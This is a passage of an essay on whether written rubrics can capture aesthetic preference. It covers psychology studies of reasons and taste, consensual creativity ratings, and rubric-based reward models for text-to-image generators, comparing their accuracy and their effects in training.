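Of the 21 controls, 20 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 women who had given reasons. About 25 days later, a researcher phoned the participants to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a satisfaction scale with an average of zero, the controls scored 0.26 and the women who had given reasons scored −0.26. Before taking the posters home, the women who had given reasons had rated their choices as highly as the controls had, so their lower satisfaction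 developed later.

Nobody else can tell a woman that she was wrong to prefer the cat, so the most useful part of the experiment is the phone call, which can show whether she came to regret it.

Wilson and colleagues think that people who look for reasons settle on whatever is easy to put into words. Someone who enjoys a Monet may be able to say only that a haystack is a dull subject, but can easily praise a joke about a cat. The women's notes fit this explanation. On average they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although the controls didn't care for these posters. Their ratings then closely matched the opinions their reasons implied, with an average correlation of 0.93. The researchers think the reasons faded over the next few weeks and the women went back to their usual way of responding to pictures.

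This resembles Isenberg's view that a critic's reasons direct people's attention rather than prove a verdict. The women's reasons seem to have directed their attention to features that mattered little to them in the long run. The result casts doubt on Beardsley's criteria, which he drew from the reasons critics give, unless critics explain their taste better than students do.

Giving reasons may change people's ratings less when they know more about the subject. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who gave reasons rated the art posters 5.6 on average and the humorous posters 6.1, while the controls rated them 7.4 and 3.6. Among women who had taken more courses, the two groups differed by less than one point on both kinds of poster. But Wilson and colleagues had course information for only 35 women, and a contrast this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. An earlier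 study of political attitudes, which Wilson also worked on, found the same pattern. The proposed explanation is that knowledgeable people hold more consistent beliefs, so the reasons they think of tend to match their feelings.

That makes an experienced art director a safer author of rubrics than a casual user, but consistent reasons can still be inaccurate. Wilson and colleagues note that someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will go on liking it, because the mistaken reason is also favourable. The mistake matters more in a rubric, because a developer who turns that person's reason into an item will train the generator to produce those colours, which the person may not care about at all.

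The experiment was small, and only eight reason-givers and one control took a humorous poster. The best-liked posters also happened to be the hardest to talk about, and Wilson and colleagues expect people to explain quite accurately why they like a can opener. Their account doesn't explain well why the reason-givers who took an art poster also ended up less satisfied than average, since these people had made the same kind of choice as nearly all the controls and should have had little to regret.

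### Jams, courses and long lists

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who had analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than the controls did. Their correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the controls, according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in the MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

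Newell and Shanks doubt that the experiment shows much about introspection. Most of the students tasted all five jams before they explained any of their reactions, so they may have been explaining unclear memories. Five students who wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent with their reasons. That is less likely in the poster experiment, where the women expected to keep their reasons to themselves and rated the posters anonymously.

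In a second experiment, Wilson and Schooler asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons first, while others rated every course on every attribute. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion, as measured by students' course evaluations, than the controls' choices did. Wilson and Schooler conclude that rating many attributes can make people discriminate less between the options. Giving reasons doesn't seem to have this effect, since the women who gave reasons for liking the posters used about as wide a range of ratings as the controls.

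A long rubric also requires a judge to work through many attributes, and simple arithmetic narrows the totals even if each item is scored well. If K equally weighted items have the same spread and any two of them correlate at ρ, the spread of their average is

√((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

times the spread of a single item. For ten items with a correlation of 0.2, that is 0.53, so the totals are only about half as spread out as the scores on one item. This is harmless in itself, because methods like the one Liu and colleagues use divide the rewards by their spread before training on them.

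Adding a plausible item to a rubric can make it worse if the item has nothing to do with what people like. Suppose a rubric adds up scores on ten items that are unrelated to each other, and people's liking depends equally on two of them. Even if the judge scores all ten perfectly, the total correlates with liking at only 0.45, which puts about 65% of pairs in the right order. A rubric with just those two items would put every pair in the right order. The developer can avoid this problem by fitting the weights to people's choices, provided the irrelevant items end up with weights near zero.

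Brauer et al. (2004) found a similar narrowing among experts. Experts whose work involves judging things as a whole made more extreme evaluations than those who usually explain things to others feature by feature. But extreme evaluations aren't necessarily more accurate, and people in different lines of work differ in other ways. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to a judge model that scores each item separately and never forms an overall preference that the list could disturb.

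Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the poster or jam experiment. Nalini Ambady did get a similar result when people judged others from brief impressions. Those who had to report their reasons were less accurate than the rest. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, that people choose better when distracted from thinking about a decision. In one of his studies, he reported that 60% of distracted people picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. According to Newell and Shanks, many researchers failed to reproduce the effect, and in an experiment with almost 400 people about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had time to think. These results undermine the idea that unconscious thought is superior, but they don't show that giving reasons leaves people's preferences unchanged.

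The research on cars also offers some support for rubrics. Most people who rated how important each attribute was to them then chose the car that their ratings favoured, so they seem to have known fairly well how much each attribute mattered to them. But the researchers had already described the cars as lists of attributes, such as mileage and luggage space. Someone judging a picture first has to work out which attributes to list, and the poster experiment suggests that people go wrong at this step.

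### Agreement without stated criteria

The consensual assessment technique, a widely used way of measuring creativity, does not require judges to give reasons for their ratings. The American psychologist Teresa Amabile set it out in 1982. Researchers collect works made for a similar task, such as collages from the same materials, and ask experts in the field to rate how creative each one is. The experts work alone, see the works in different random orders, and compare them with one another rather than with masterpieces. They receive no definition of creativity. Baer, Kaufman and Gentile's *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* reproduces instructions from an earlier study, which told judges that what creativity meant to them "can remain a mystery". If the judges agree well enough, their average rating becomes the measure. *Amabile's Consensual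 Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) points out that this removes the need for explicit criteria, since the judges may not know why they rate a work as they do.

Panels of experts often produce very reliable average ratings, but these can hide a good deal of disagreement between judges, as with the artworks in Vienna. Baer and his co-authors had 13 writers, teachers and psychologists rate work by American eighth-grade pupils. The reliability of the average was 0.94 for stories, 0.96 for personal narratives and 0.87 for poems. Three random pairs of judges for each kind of writing had average correlations of 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66. But by the formula used for the Vienna artworks, the panel's averages would be this reliable if two judges typically correlated at only 0.55, 0.63 and 0.34. The random pairs apparently agreed more than the panel as a whole. The pupils also varied widely in ability,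 which makes agreement easier. Experts would probably agree less about images that one generator made for the same prompt.

### Poets, students and science-fiction haiku

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether judges need to be experts. Ten published poets and 106 students rated 205 short science-fiction poems that other college students had written in about ten minutes. *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) repeated the comparison with short stories, using ten writers as the experts.

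| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average of 10 experts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Reliability of the average of 106 students | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Estimated reliability with only 10 students | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | 0.22 | 0.71 |

For the poems, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.33 between two poets and 0.12 between two students. The students' average was reliable only because there were so many of them. If both groups had been responding to the same quality, their averages would have correlated at about √(0.83 × 0.94), or 0.88. They actually correlated at 0.22, so the students were noisier judges and, as a group, also had a different standard. For the stories the two standards were much closer, perhaps because students read more fiction than poetry, as Kaufman and his co-authors suggest.

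A developer therefore has to decide whose agreement counts. Kaufman and Baer (2012) say in *Beyond New and Appropriate* that experts' opinions should prevail, because non-experts might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium and their agreement would prove nothing about the film. This view is close to Hume's appeal to qualified critics. But the 2008 paper also compares the students' ratings to popular film awards, which may be the better guide to what audiences enjoy. Most image generator users are probably more like the students than the poets.

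Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right either. The 2008 paper concedes that expert judges might share inappropriate standards, which a high reliability figure could not reveal. Experts also don't always agree. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which teachers and music theorists agreed with one another, but three composers did not agree among themselves.

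In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) criticise how loosely researchers apply the consensual assessment technique. Some studies use two judges and others more than a hundred, with rating scales of three to ten points. Researchers have no settled rule for who counts as an expert, and in one study of fashion illustrations, three novices agreed with one another about as well as three professionals did. In another data set, each judge seems to have given more than 3,500 ratings, though nobody knows how many works a person can really compare.

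### Recovering criteria from judgments

The technique gives particularists some support, because it shows that people can agree about quality without a list of criteria. A generalist can reply that the judges already had criteria. Amabile thought that experts absorb the standards of their field through education and experience, and Kaufman and his co-authors think that both the poets and the students applied shared internal standards. Comparing the ratings with the poems might then reveal those standards. It might show, for example, that the poets rewarded a surprising last line and the students a clear story.

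The agreement by itself doesn't show that anyone could write such standards down, since a pattern can be learnable even if no one can state it. People, too, can pick up a standard without hearing it described, and Kant and Sibley would have expected examples to work better than rules. In a study that Kaufman, Baer and Cole discuss, five people with backgrounds in psychology trained by looking at drawings alongside artists' ratings of them. They then rated 20 drawings, and their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for overall creativity. However, the researchers didn't test untrained people, who might have agreed with the artists anyway.

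Some criteria seem more widely shared than others. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which experts and interested non-experts rated student art for originality, craftsmanship and quality. The two groups' ratings were related for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. A rubric item such as "shows good craftsmanship" may therefore mean different things to the people who write it and the people who use the generator, even if both would agree that it belongs in the rubric.

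When people write criteria by introspection, they start from reasons and hope that their choices follow them. Kao and colleagues instead start from the choices, recorded as preference pairs, and look for written criteria that predict them. This can turn up features that nobody would have thought to mention, and it gives little weight to reasons that sound good but don't affect what people pick. Even criteria that predict people's choices may not be their real reasons.

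Criteria inferred from people's choices still have to be put into words, so if nobody can say what is attractive about Monet's water lilies, a language model that proposes criteria may miss it too. A developer can partly measure this loss by training a scalar reward model on the same choices. If the reward model predicts new choices much better than the best written criteria do, the criteria have left something out. The comparison is only as good as the choices, and asking raters to justify themselves first may distort them. A developer who also wants people's reasons should ask for them after the choice, because the women who explained their taste beforehand took home different posters from those who did not.

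## Whether written criteria predict which image people choose

Researchers can test a list of criteria and a scalar reward model the same way, by using each to predict which of two images generated from the same prompt a person chose. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The LAION aesthetic predictor, an early scalar model, rates how an image looks without using the prompt. ImageReward and PickScore, both from 2023, also use the prompt and were trained on people's comparisons of images. Ma, Wu and colleagues trained a scalar model on 1.17 million preference pairs (*HPSv3*, 2025).

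### Learning rules from 256 choices

In May 2026 Kao and colleagues published AutoRubric-T2I, which learns a list of rules from only 256 preference pairs. It works in six steps.

1. The researchers pick pairs with varied prompts in which, according to an existing reward model, one image is clearly better.
2. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, sees the prompt, both images and the person's choice, and explains why someone would prefer the chosen image.
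3. The same model turns its explanations into general rules and merges the duplicates.
4. A judge model looks at one image at a time and answers yes or no to each rule. The probability of "yes" is the image's score on that rule.
5. A regression gives each rule a weight, and many rules get a weight of zero.
6. Gemini looks at 16 pairs that the current rules get wrong, works out what the rules missed and proposes new ones. The cycle runs for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the list that does best on separate pairs.

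For the regression, let zᵢ be 1 if people preferred image A in pair i, and −1 if they preferred image B. Let dᵢⱼ be A's score on rule j minus B's. The regression picks the weights that minimise

λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ dᵢⱼ)).

The second part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the weighted total favours the chosen image. (The paper's formula is missing a minus sign. As printed, minimising it would favour wrong predictions.) The first part is a penalty of λ for every unit of weight. If a rule reduces the loss by less than its weight adds to the penalty, its best weight is exactly zero, which removes the rule. The researchers also discard rules with negative weights and keep at most about 20.

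Gemini is told which image won, so it can always find something to praise in it, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their own choices. The regression filters out some of these bad explanations by giving little or no weight to reasons that sound good but don't separate chosen images from rejected ones.

But the regression can only select from the rules it receives, and the instructions to Gemini restrict those rules. They limit its explanations to visual quality and the match with the prompt, and list what to consider under each, including sharpness, rich detail, composition and colour harmony. They also call for rules that a judge can apply "objectively and deterministically". If people chose a picture because it was serene, the rules could easily omit that reason.

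Kao and colleagues tested the rules on the image-generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 1,000 pairs of images labeled with experts' choices. The table shows the percentage of those choices that each judge model predicted correctly. Each range in the last column spans the results for two lists of rules, one learned from HPSv3's pairs and one from PickScore's.

| Judge model | Sees both images, no rules | Scores one image at a time, no rules | Scores one image at a time, learned rules |
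|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 58.0 | 62.4–62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 56.9 | 65.4–67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 62.1 | 70.8–71.4 |

On the same pairs, HPSv3 reached 59.4%, PickScore 57.4% and ImageReward 53.0%. Even the smallest judge model using the learned rules did better than all three.

The middle column counts a tie as half right. For Qwen3-VL-8B without rules, the paper stresses a lower figure, 26.5%, which counts ties as wrong. Together, the two figures imply that this judge scored both images equally in about 63% of pairs, so most of the gain from 26.5% to 62.5% comes from breaking ties. Breaking ties is useful in training because equal scores provide no training signal to a generator, but breaking them at random would have given about 58% accuracy, 4.5 points below the learned rules.

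Scalar models do better on the kind of data they learned from. On HPSv3's own test pairs, HPSv3 predicted 74.0% of choices, compared with 63.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 70.0% for Gemini 3 Flash using rules learned from the same collection.

### One rubric for every prompt, or a new one each time

Tian, Liu and colleagues, in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), also start from people's choices but fit no weights to the criteria. Given a pair of images and the one that was preferred, a model writes five candidate rubrics to explain the choice. A separate model call checks whether each rubric favours the chosen image when applied to that pair. If it doesn't, a model revises the rubric up to five times, and the researchers discard it if it still fails. A model then merges the surviving rubrics into one list organised by theme. The judge model uses the whole list to compare two images and pick a winner.

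The check is weak because a rubric only has to justify the one choice it was written to explain. About 87% of the candidates passed at the first attempt and fewer than 4% failed altogether, which suggests that a capable model can find a plausible justification for almost any choice. Predicting choices on new pairs is a stronger test, and the table gives the percentage of correct predictions on two sets of new pairs. HPDv3 is the dataset used to train HPSv3.

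| | HPDv3 | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 54.0 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, alone | 67.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with rubric | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5, alone | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5, with rubric | 76.1 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with rubric | 78.3 | 78.9 |

The rubric raised every judge model's score by 1.7 to 5.1 points. On HPDv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a rubric did slightly better than a scalar model trained on more than a million pairs from that collection. On the other set, it did nearly 19 points better, but it was already 15 points ahead without a rubric. Part of that lead probably comes from matching images to prompts more accurately, since Su and colleagues found that scalar models are poor at checking what an image contains.

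RubricRM, which Kan and colleagues published in August 2026, writes a new rubric for each prompt. It usually picks three or four criteria, gives them weights that add up to one, describes what each score from 0 to 4 means, and then scores both images. For the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", one of its training examples used these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
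|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Thematic depiction | 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Structural integrity | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **1.6** | **2.5** |

Image B wins mainly because it has the right camera angle, although A depicts the theme better.

To make such examples, the researchers showed Gemini 3.1 Pro a pair of images with the human choice and asked for a rubric and scores. They discarded any example whose total scores contradicted the choice. They first trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5, to imitate about 17,000 of these examples. They then trained it to score another 15,000 pairs using fixed rubrics, rewarding it for matching Gemini's score differences on each criterion. The larger version of RubricRM predicted 72.0% of choices on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 60.2% for HPSv3 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro without a rubric. The three were much closer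 on GenAI-Bench, with RubricRM at 74.1%, HPSv3 at 70.9% and Gemini at 73.9%.

A rubric written for one prompt could in principle express Davies's idea that each kind of work has its own principles. RubricRM's rubrics, however, differ less than one might expect. On a measure of similarity between two sets of criteria, rubrics for the same prompt scored 0.76, rubrics for prompts of the same type 0.60, and rubrics for prompts of different types 0.56.

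### What the criteria are about

Kao and colleagues print four final lists, with 76 rules in all. The table below sorts the rules by their main concern. Some are hard to place, and about four more would go in the appeal column if read more generously.

| Judge model and source of pairs | Rules | Prompt-following, realism or defects | Appeal | Share of weight on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HPSv3 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 29% |
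| Qwen3-VL-8B, PickScore | 22 | 20 | 2 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, HPSv3 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, PickScore | 20 | 16 | 4 | 22% |
| **Total** | **76** | **65** | **11** | |

Typical rules are that an image should include every requested object, render hands correctly, or have sharp and detailed textures. Between 15 and 20 of the 76 rules contain what Sibley would call an aesthetic term, such as "sophisticated" lighting, the "grandeur" of a subject or an "immersive" presentation. There is no rule that a picture should be beautiful or its composition balanced.

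One of the few rules about appeal says that watercolours should be luminous and not "muddy". The judge model is told to answer "yes" whenever a rule mentions something that the prompt doesn't, so this rule only matters for prompts that mention watercolour. That makes it a principle of the kind Davies described. But deciding whether a watercolour is luminous or muddy takes taste, and the rule leaves that difficult decision to the judge model.

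Other rules reflect the taste of a particular group. The rule with the second-largest weight in the first list favours a coherent subject over "chaotic or abstract compositions". The majority in HPSv3's data may well share that preference, but 28% of the people in Higashi's first group preferred abstract art.

More than a dozen rules give one consideration priority over another, such as letting atmosphere sometimes outweigh literal accuracy. A judge model that sees a single image and answers yes or no can't really apply such a rule, since it has no second image to compare. Yet several of these rules have substantial weights. The judge may be responding to the general sense of the words and answering "yes" more often for images it would rate highly overall. If so, the rule helps predict people's choices without describing how the judge reached its answer.

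The weights were also learned from only 256 pairs. The rule with the largest weight in the last list concerns the material of well-known objects, "such as the brushed stainless steel of a DeLorean", and a handful of pairs may have been enough to rank it first.

The image rubric in Tian and colleagues' paper has ten themes with four tips each. Two themes, composition and colour, concern appeal, and most of their tips use aesthetic terms such as "harmony", "balance" or "jarring". The other eight cover realism, fine detail, legible text and visible defects. None of the tips covers whether the image matches the prompt, although the judge model also receives the prompt. Several tips list smooth surfaces or surreal elements as faults, so a judge model that applied them literally would mark down a woodcut for its flat surfaces or a Dalí painting for its melting clocks.

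The rubrics used to train RubricRM have a similar emphasis. Composition and perspective make up 7% of the criteria, and lighting and atmosphere another 6%. Even these groups include criteria about following the prompt, such as the overhead shot mentioned above. The largest group, at 18%, is visual quality, which mostly covers whether the image is coherent and free of flaws.

### How much comes from the judge and how much from the text

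In Tian and colleagues' tests, the choice of judge model affected accuracy several times as much as adding a rubric. With no rubric, replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised accuracy by 9.4 points on HPDv3 and 17.5 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Adding a rubric raised it by 1.7 to 3.7 points on HPDv3 and 3.8 to 5.1 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2. Kao and colleagues similarly found that, with learned rules, the strongest judge model beat the weakest by 8 to 9 points, but the rules hardly improved on what Gemini 3 Flash achieved by looking at both images together.

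In another experiment, Tian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed only which model wrote the rubric.

| Author of the rubric | Correct predictions on HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5 |
| GPT-5 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2 |

Gemini gained about half as much from a much weaker model's rubric as from its own. But Gemini with its own rubric scored 78.3% in the main experiment and 79.2% in this one, so differences of about one point may mean very little. Scores vary even more between the three papers. Without a rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 57.6%, 59.4% and 61.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a spread about as large as the effect of a typical rubric.

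Searching through more candidate rubrics can make a weak judge considerably more accurate. On HPDv3, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly predicted 69.8% of choices with one candidate rubric per image pair before merging, and 74.4% with 20. The latter is 7.2 points higher than its accuracy with no rubric.

Poorly chosen criteria can also make a model's predictions less accurate. Kao and colleagues adapted an older method from text to images. The method picks rules for their variety, not for how well they predict choices. When given the resulting list, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 58.6% of choices on Multimodal RewardBench 2, about 12 points below the 70.8% it reached without rules when it saw both images. The best list improved its accuracy by less than one point.

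Judge models' verdicts also depend on the order in which they see the images. Tian and colleagues tested them on each HPDv3 pair in both orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.7% of the time in the original order but only 61.5% with the images swapped, so its verdict changed in at least 30% of pairs. The rubric narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly, from 30.2 to 27.8 points.

Adding a fixed set of sample comparisons, with images, human choices and reasons, reduced the gap much more, to 8.9 points, and raised average accuracy from 78.3% to 90.8%. Even Qwen3-VL-8B reached 85.0%. This fits Kant's view that taste needs examples more than precepts, although these examples came with written reasons. The gain is surprisingly large, since HPSv3 learned from far more examples in the same collection and reached only 76.9%. Other groups need to confirm the result.

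Kan and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5 to write rubrics and another, on the same pairs of images, only to name the winner. The copy that wrote rubrics predicted 70.3% of choices on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and 73.0% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 66.4% and 71.1% for the other copy. Writing out criteria seems to help. But the rubric-writing copy also learned from Gemini's detailed analysis of every image, so part of its advantage may come from the stronger model's ability to see what was in the images.

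### How far people agree

How often people agree with each other limits how well any method can predict their choices. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs and report that the artists' choices converged 80% of the time. If this means that an artist typically sided with the majority in 80% of pairs, no fixed set of answers could match one artist's choices more often than that. If it means that two artists agreed on 80% of pairs, the limit is about 89%.

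The main HPDv3 collection shows more agreement than this, partly by design. To label pairs, people first had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, compared with 24% for someone who agrees 70% of the time. The test excludes careless people, but also attentive people with unusual taste. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and HPSv3 was trained only on pairs where confidence in their agreement exceeded 95%. Together, the test and the confidence threshold removed most of the disagreements that matter to the third view.

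Kan and colleagues had three experts check the pairs in GenAI-Bench and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original choice. This filtering raised the scores of PickScore, HPSv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and RubricRM by 9 to 11 points, with RubricRM rising from 74.1% to 84.5%. Some of the removed pairs were plainly mislabelled, but many of the models' "mistakes" on the full set were probably on pairs where people disagree.

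*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that people agreed less on which of two images was better when the images came from generators of similar quality. In training, every image in a group comes from the same generator, so a reward model is likely to predict people's choices less accurately there than on pairs that include an obviously weaker generator.

### When detail counts against a picture

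Some scalar models have the more specific fault of giving lower scores to images with more detail than the prompt asks for. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), had language models expand short prompts with details of style, lighting and texture. They generated images from both versions and scored all of them against the short prompt. The appendix reports average scores for 800 prompts and six generators. On every generator, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore gave the more detailed images lower scores, while the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, gave them higher ones.

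Ba and colleagues trace the fault to the models these rewards grew out of, which measure how well an image matches a text. They approximate the match as

information that image and text share / √(information in the text × information in the image).

If a prompt contains 4 units of information and an image shows exactly those, the score is 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. If the image adds 5 units of texture and atmosphere, the score falls to 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67, even though it still shows everything the prompt asked for.

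The researchers assumed that people would prefer the detailed images and didn't collect choices to confirm it. PickScore also rated a detailed image higher in 75% of comparisons with ordinary images that people had liked, although here the detailed image came from a newer generator. Ba and colleagues' own model, which takes only the image as input, rated the detailed image higher every time. But rating detailed images higher evidently doesn't make a model good at predicting people's choices. On pairs that people had judged, that model predicted 65% of choices, compared with 75% for PickScore and 51% for the LAION predictor.

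A rubric can avoid this fault, because extra texture doesn't lower the score for "three lemons visible". But a rubric can also reward detail too much. The most heavily weighted rule in one of Kao and colleagues' lists rewards detailed textures such as skin pores and fabric weaves, so a spare ink drawing could lose points for the sparseness that makes it good.

### Written taste or directed attention

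The results better fit the idea that written criteria tell a capable judge model where to look than the idea that they capture taste itself. 256 choices probably could not teach a model taste from scratch, since HPSv3 used more than a million, but they are enough to pick out which of a judge's existing abilities to rely on. Tian and colleagues similarly conclude that the problem is the lack of a clear way for judge models to apply what they know, "not a deficit of knowledge". On this reading, a rubric works by directing attention, much as Isenberg thought a critic's reasons do.

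The criteria also depend on which model writes them. Kan and colleagues gave Gemini, Claude and GPT the same image pairs and human choices, and asked each to write rubrics explaining the choices. On average, 53% of the criteria overlapped, measured against the shorter rubric in each comparison. Different reasons can justify the same choice, and the researchers warn against treating RubricRM's criteria as objective standards or guaranteed causal explanations.

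Still, written rules do carry some information about what particular people like. On HPSv3's test pairs, Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of choices without rules when it saw both images, 66.8% with rules learned from PickScore's pairs, and 70.0% with rules learned from HPSv3's. The judge was the same each time, so the HPSv3 rules must have contained some information about the preferences in that collection. Those preferences may concern sharpness or realism as much as beauty.

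This gives generalists some support, since short lists of general rules do predict choices on new prompts. But Sibley would have expected most of these rules to work, because they exclude flaws such as melted hands and missing objects without specifying what makes a picture without such flaws beautiful. A harder test would use pairs in which both images follow the prompt equally well and neither has visible defects. If removing a rubric's items on visual appeal didn't change its predictions on such pairs, the judge would be relying on its own taste rather than on those items.

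## Whether criteria still work once a model is trained on them

A judge model can do well on a test of existing images and still be a poor reward, because training can steer the generator towards images that the judge overrates.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose 1% of a generator's images have a waxy gloss that people dislike, and a judge model overrates those images but rates all the others correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain a glossy image, so this fault lowers the judge's test accuracy by at most two percentage points, and researchers could easily miss it.

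The fault matters far more in training. If training perfectly maximised the average reward minus the KL penalty, which β scales, the generator would make each image with a probability proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(reward / β).

Suppose the judge scores every glossy image 0.2 higher than the rest, which is what the still-life rubric awarded for light from the left. The share of glossy images rises from 1% to 7% if β is 0.1, to 36% if β is 0.05, and to more than 99% if β is 0.02. The judge is as accurate as before on the original images, but when β is 0.02, nearly everything the generator makes is a kind of image the judge gets wrong. Real training stops short of this limit, so these figures show how strongly training can favor glossy images but don't predict what share a given generator will produce.

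Random errors in scores do less damage than errors that always favour the same kind of image, because a generator can learn to make that kind. If an image's score is its quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of the amount by which a high-scoring image beats the average score is real quality. Training on such scores is inefficient, but the images keep getting better.

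Scalar reward models and rubrics can both have such errors. In a rubric, they can come from an item that rewards the wrong thing, a missing item, or a judge model that misreads the picture.

### RubricRL's checklists

Feng and colleagues released RubricRL in November 2025, which they believe was the first rubric reward for training image generators. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, reads each prompt and proposes about ten criteria. The researchers repeat the request several times with the suggested categories in a different order, pool the answers, and have o4-mini pick the ten most important. During training, o4-mini scores each image 1 or 0 on each criterion, and the reward is the average score.

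They compared this reward with others under the same training set-up. The table shows some of the results for Qwen-Image, one of four generators they trained. CLIPScore is an older measure of how well an image matches a text.

| Reward used in training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 82.4 | 5.33 |
| CLIPScore | 0.85 | 85.1 | 5.31 |
| HPSv2 | 0.79 | 85.3 | 5.78 |
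| RubricRL | 0.91 | 86.2 | 5.68 |

The rubric also gave the best overall scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench for the other three generators. Both benchmarks test prompt-following, and the researchers designed the rubrics with them in mind. They told o4-mini to use six or seven of the ten rubric items to check whether the image follows the prompt, and called these items "GenEval indicators". The other three or four items cover visual quality, prioritizing realism and a consistent scene.

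Some checklists include an "Aesthetic Quality" item. In the sample checklist, for a picture of a white cat playing soccer with a brown dog, this item requires sharp focus, realistic lighting and shadows, natural textures, and no rendering artefacts. These criteria mostly describe technical soundness, so a dull picture could meet them all.

The last column of the table reports a separate check of whether better prompt-following had made the images less attractive. Feng and colleagues scored the images with a pretrained aesthetic predictor, and Qwen-Image's score rose from 5.33 to 5.68. This is encouraging, but the predictor is itself a scalar model, and it appears to be the LAION predictor, which did barely better than guessing in Ba and colleagues' test. The LAION predictor is also built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. HPSv2, the only reward that beat the rubric on this measure,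 is built on CLIP too, which may have helped it.

The rubric's advantage also depended on which model applied it. On a generator built from the language model Phi3, training with RubricRL raised the GenEval score from 0.76 to 0.85 with o4-mini as the judge, but only to 0.79 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 0.81, about the same as training with CLIPScore, which uses no written criteria.

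### What the benchmarks count

In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, Tian and colleagues train an image generator on comparisons. The generator makes two images for each prompt, and a judge model picks the better one using the same rubric for all prompts. The winner earns a reward of 1 and the loser −0.1. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the generator FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 83.84 to 85.76 on DPG-Bench.

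GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture shows the right objects with the right attributes. DPG-Bench uses paragraph-long prompts and asks a series of questions about whether the details are there. An ugly picture can score well on both. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report from Tencent's WeChat Vision team, compares current generators and suggests that GenEval scores have little to do with how good a picture looks. Qwen-Image scores 0.87 on GenEval and Nano-Banana-Pro only 0.78, but on the aesthetics part of another benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench, Nano-Banana-Pro leads 61.6 to 48.6.

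Tian and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with the same judges but no rubric, which makes it possible to see what the written criteria added.

| Judge in training | GenEval, no rubric | GenEval, rubric | DPG-Bench, no rubric | DPG-Bench, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84.67 | 85.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 84.97 | 85.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.80 | 85.02 | 85.76 |

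With Gemini as the judge, the GenEval score rose 14 points with the rubric and 11 without it. The rubric helped in every case, but it is hard to say how, since it has no item on following the prompt. Its items on plausible, cleanly drawn objects may have led to pictures whose contents the detector could identify more easily, or any sensible list may make the judge examine pictures more carefully.

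### The hat, the snowball and the extra person

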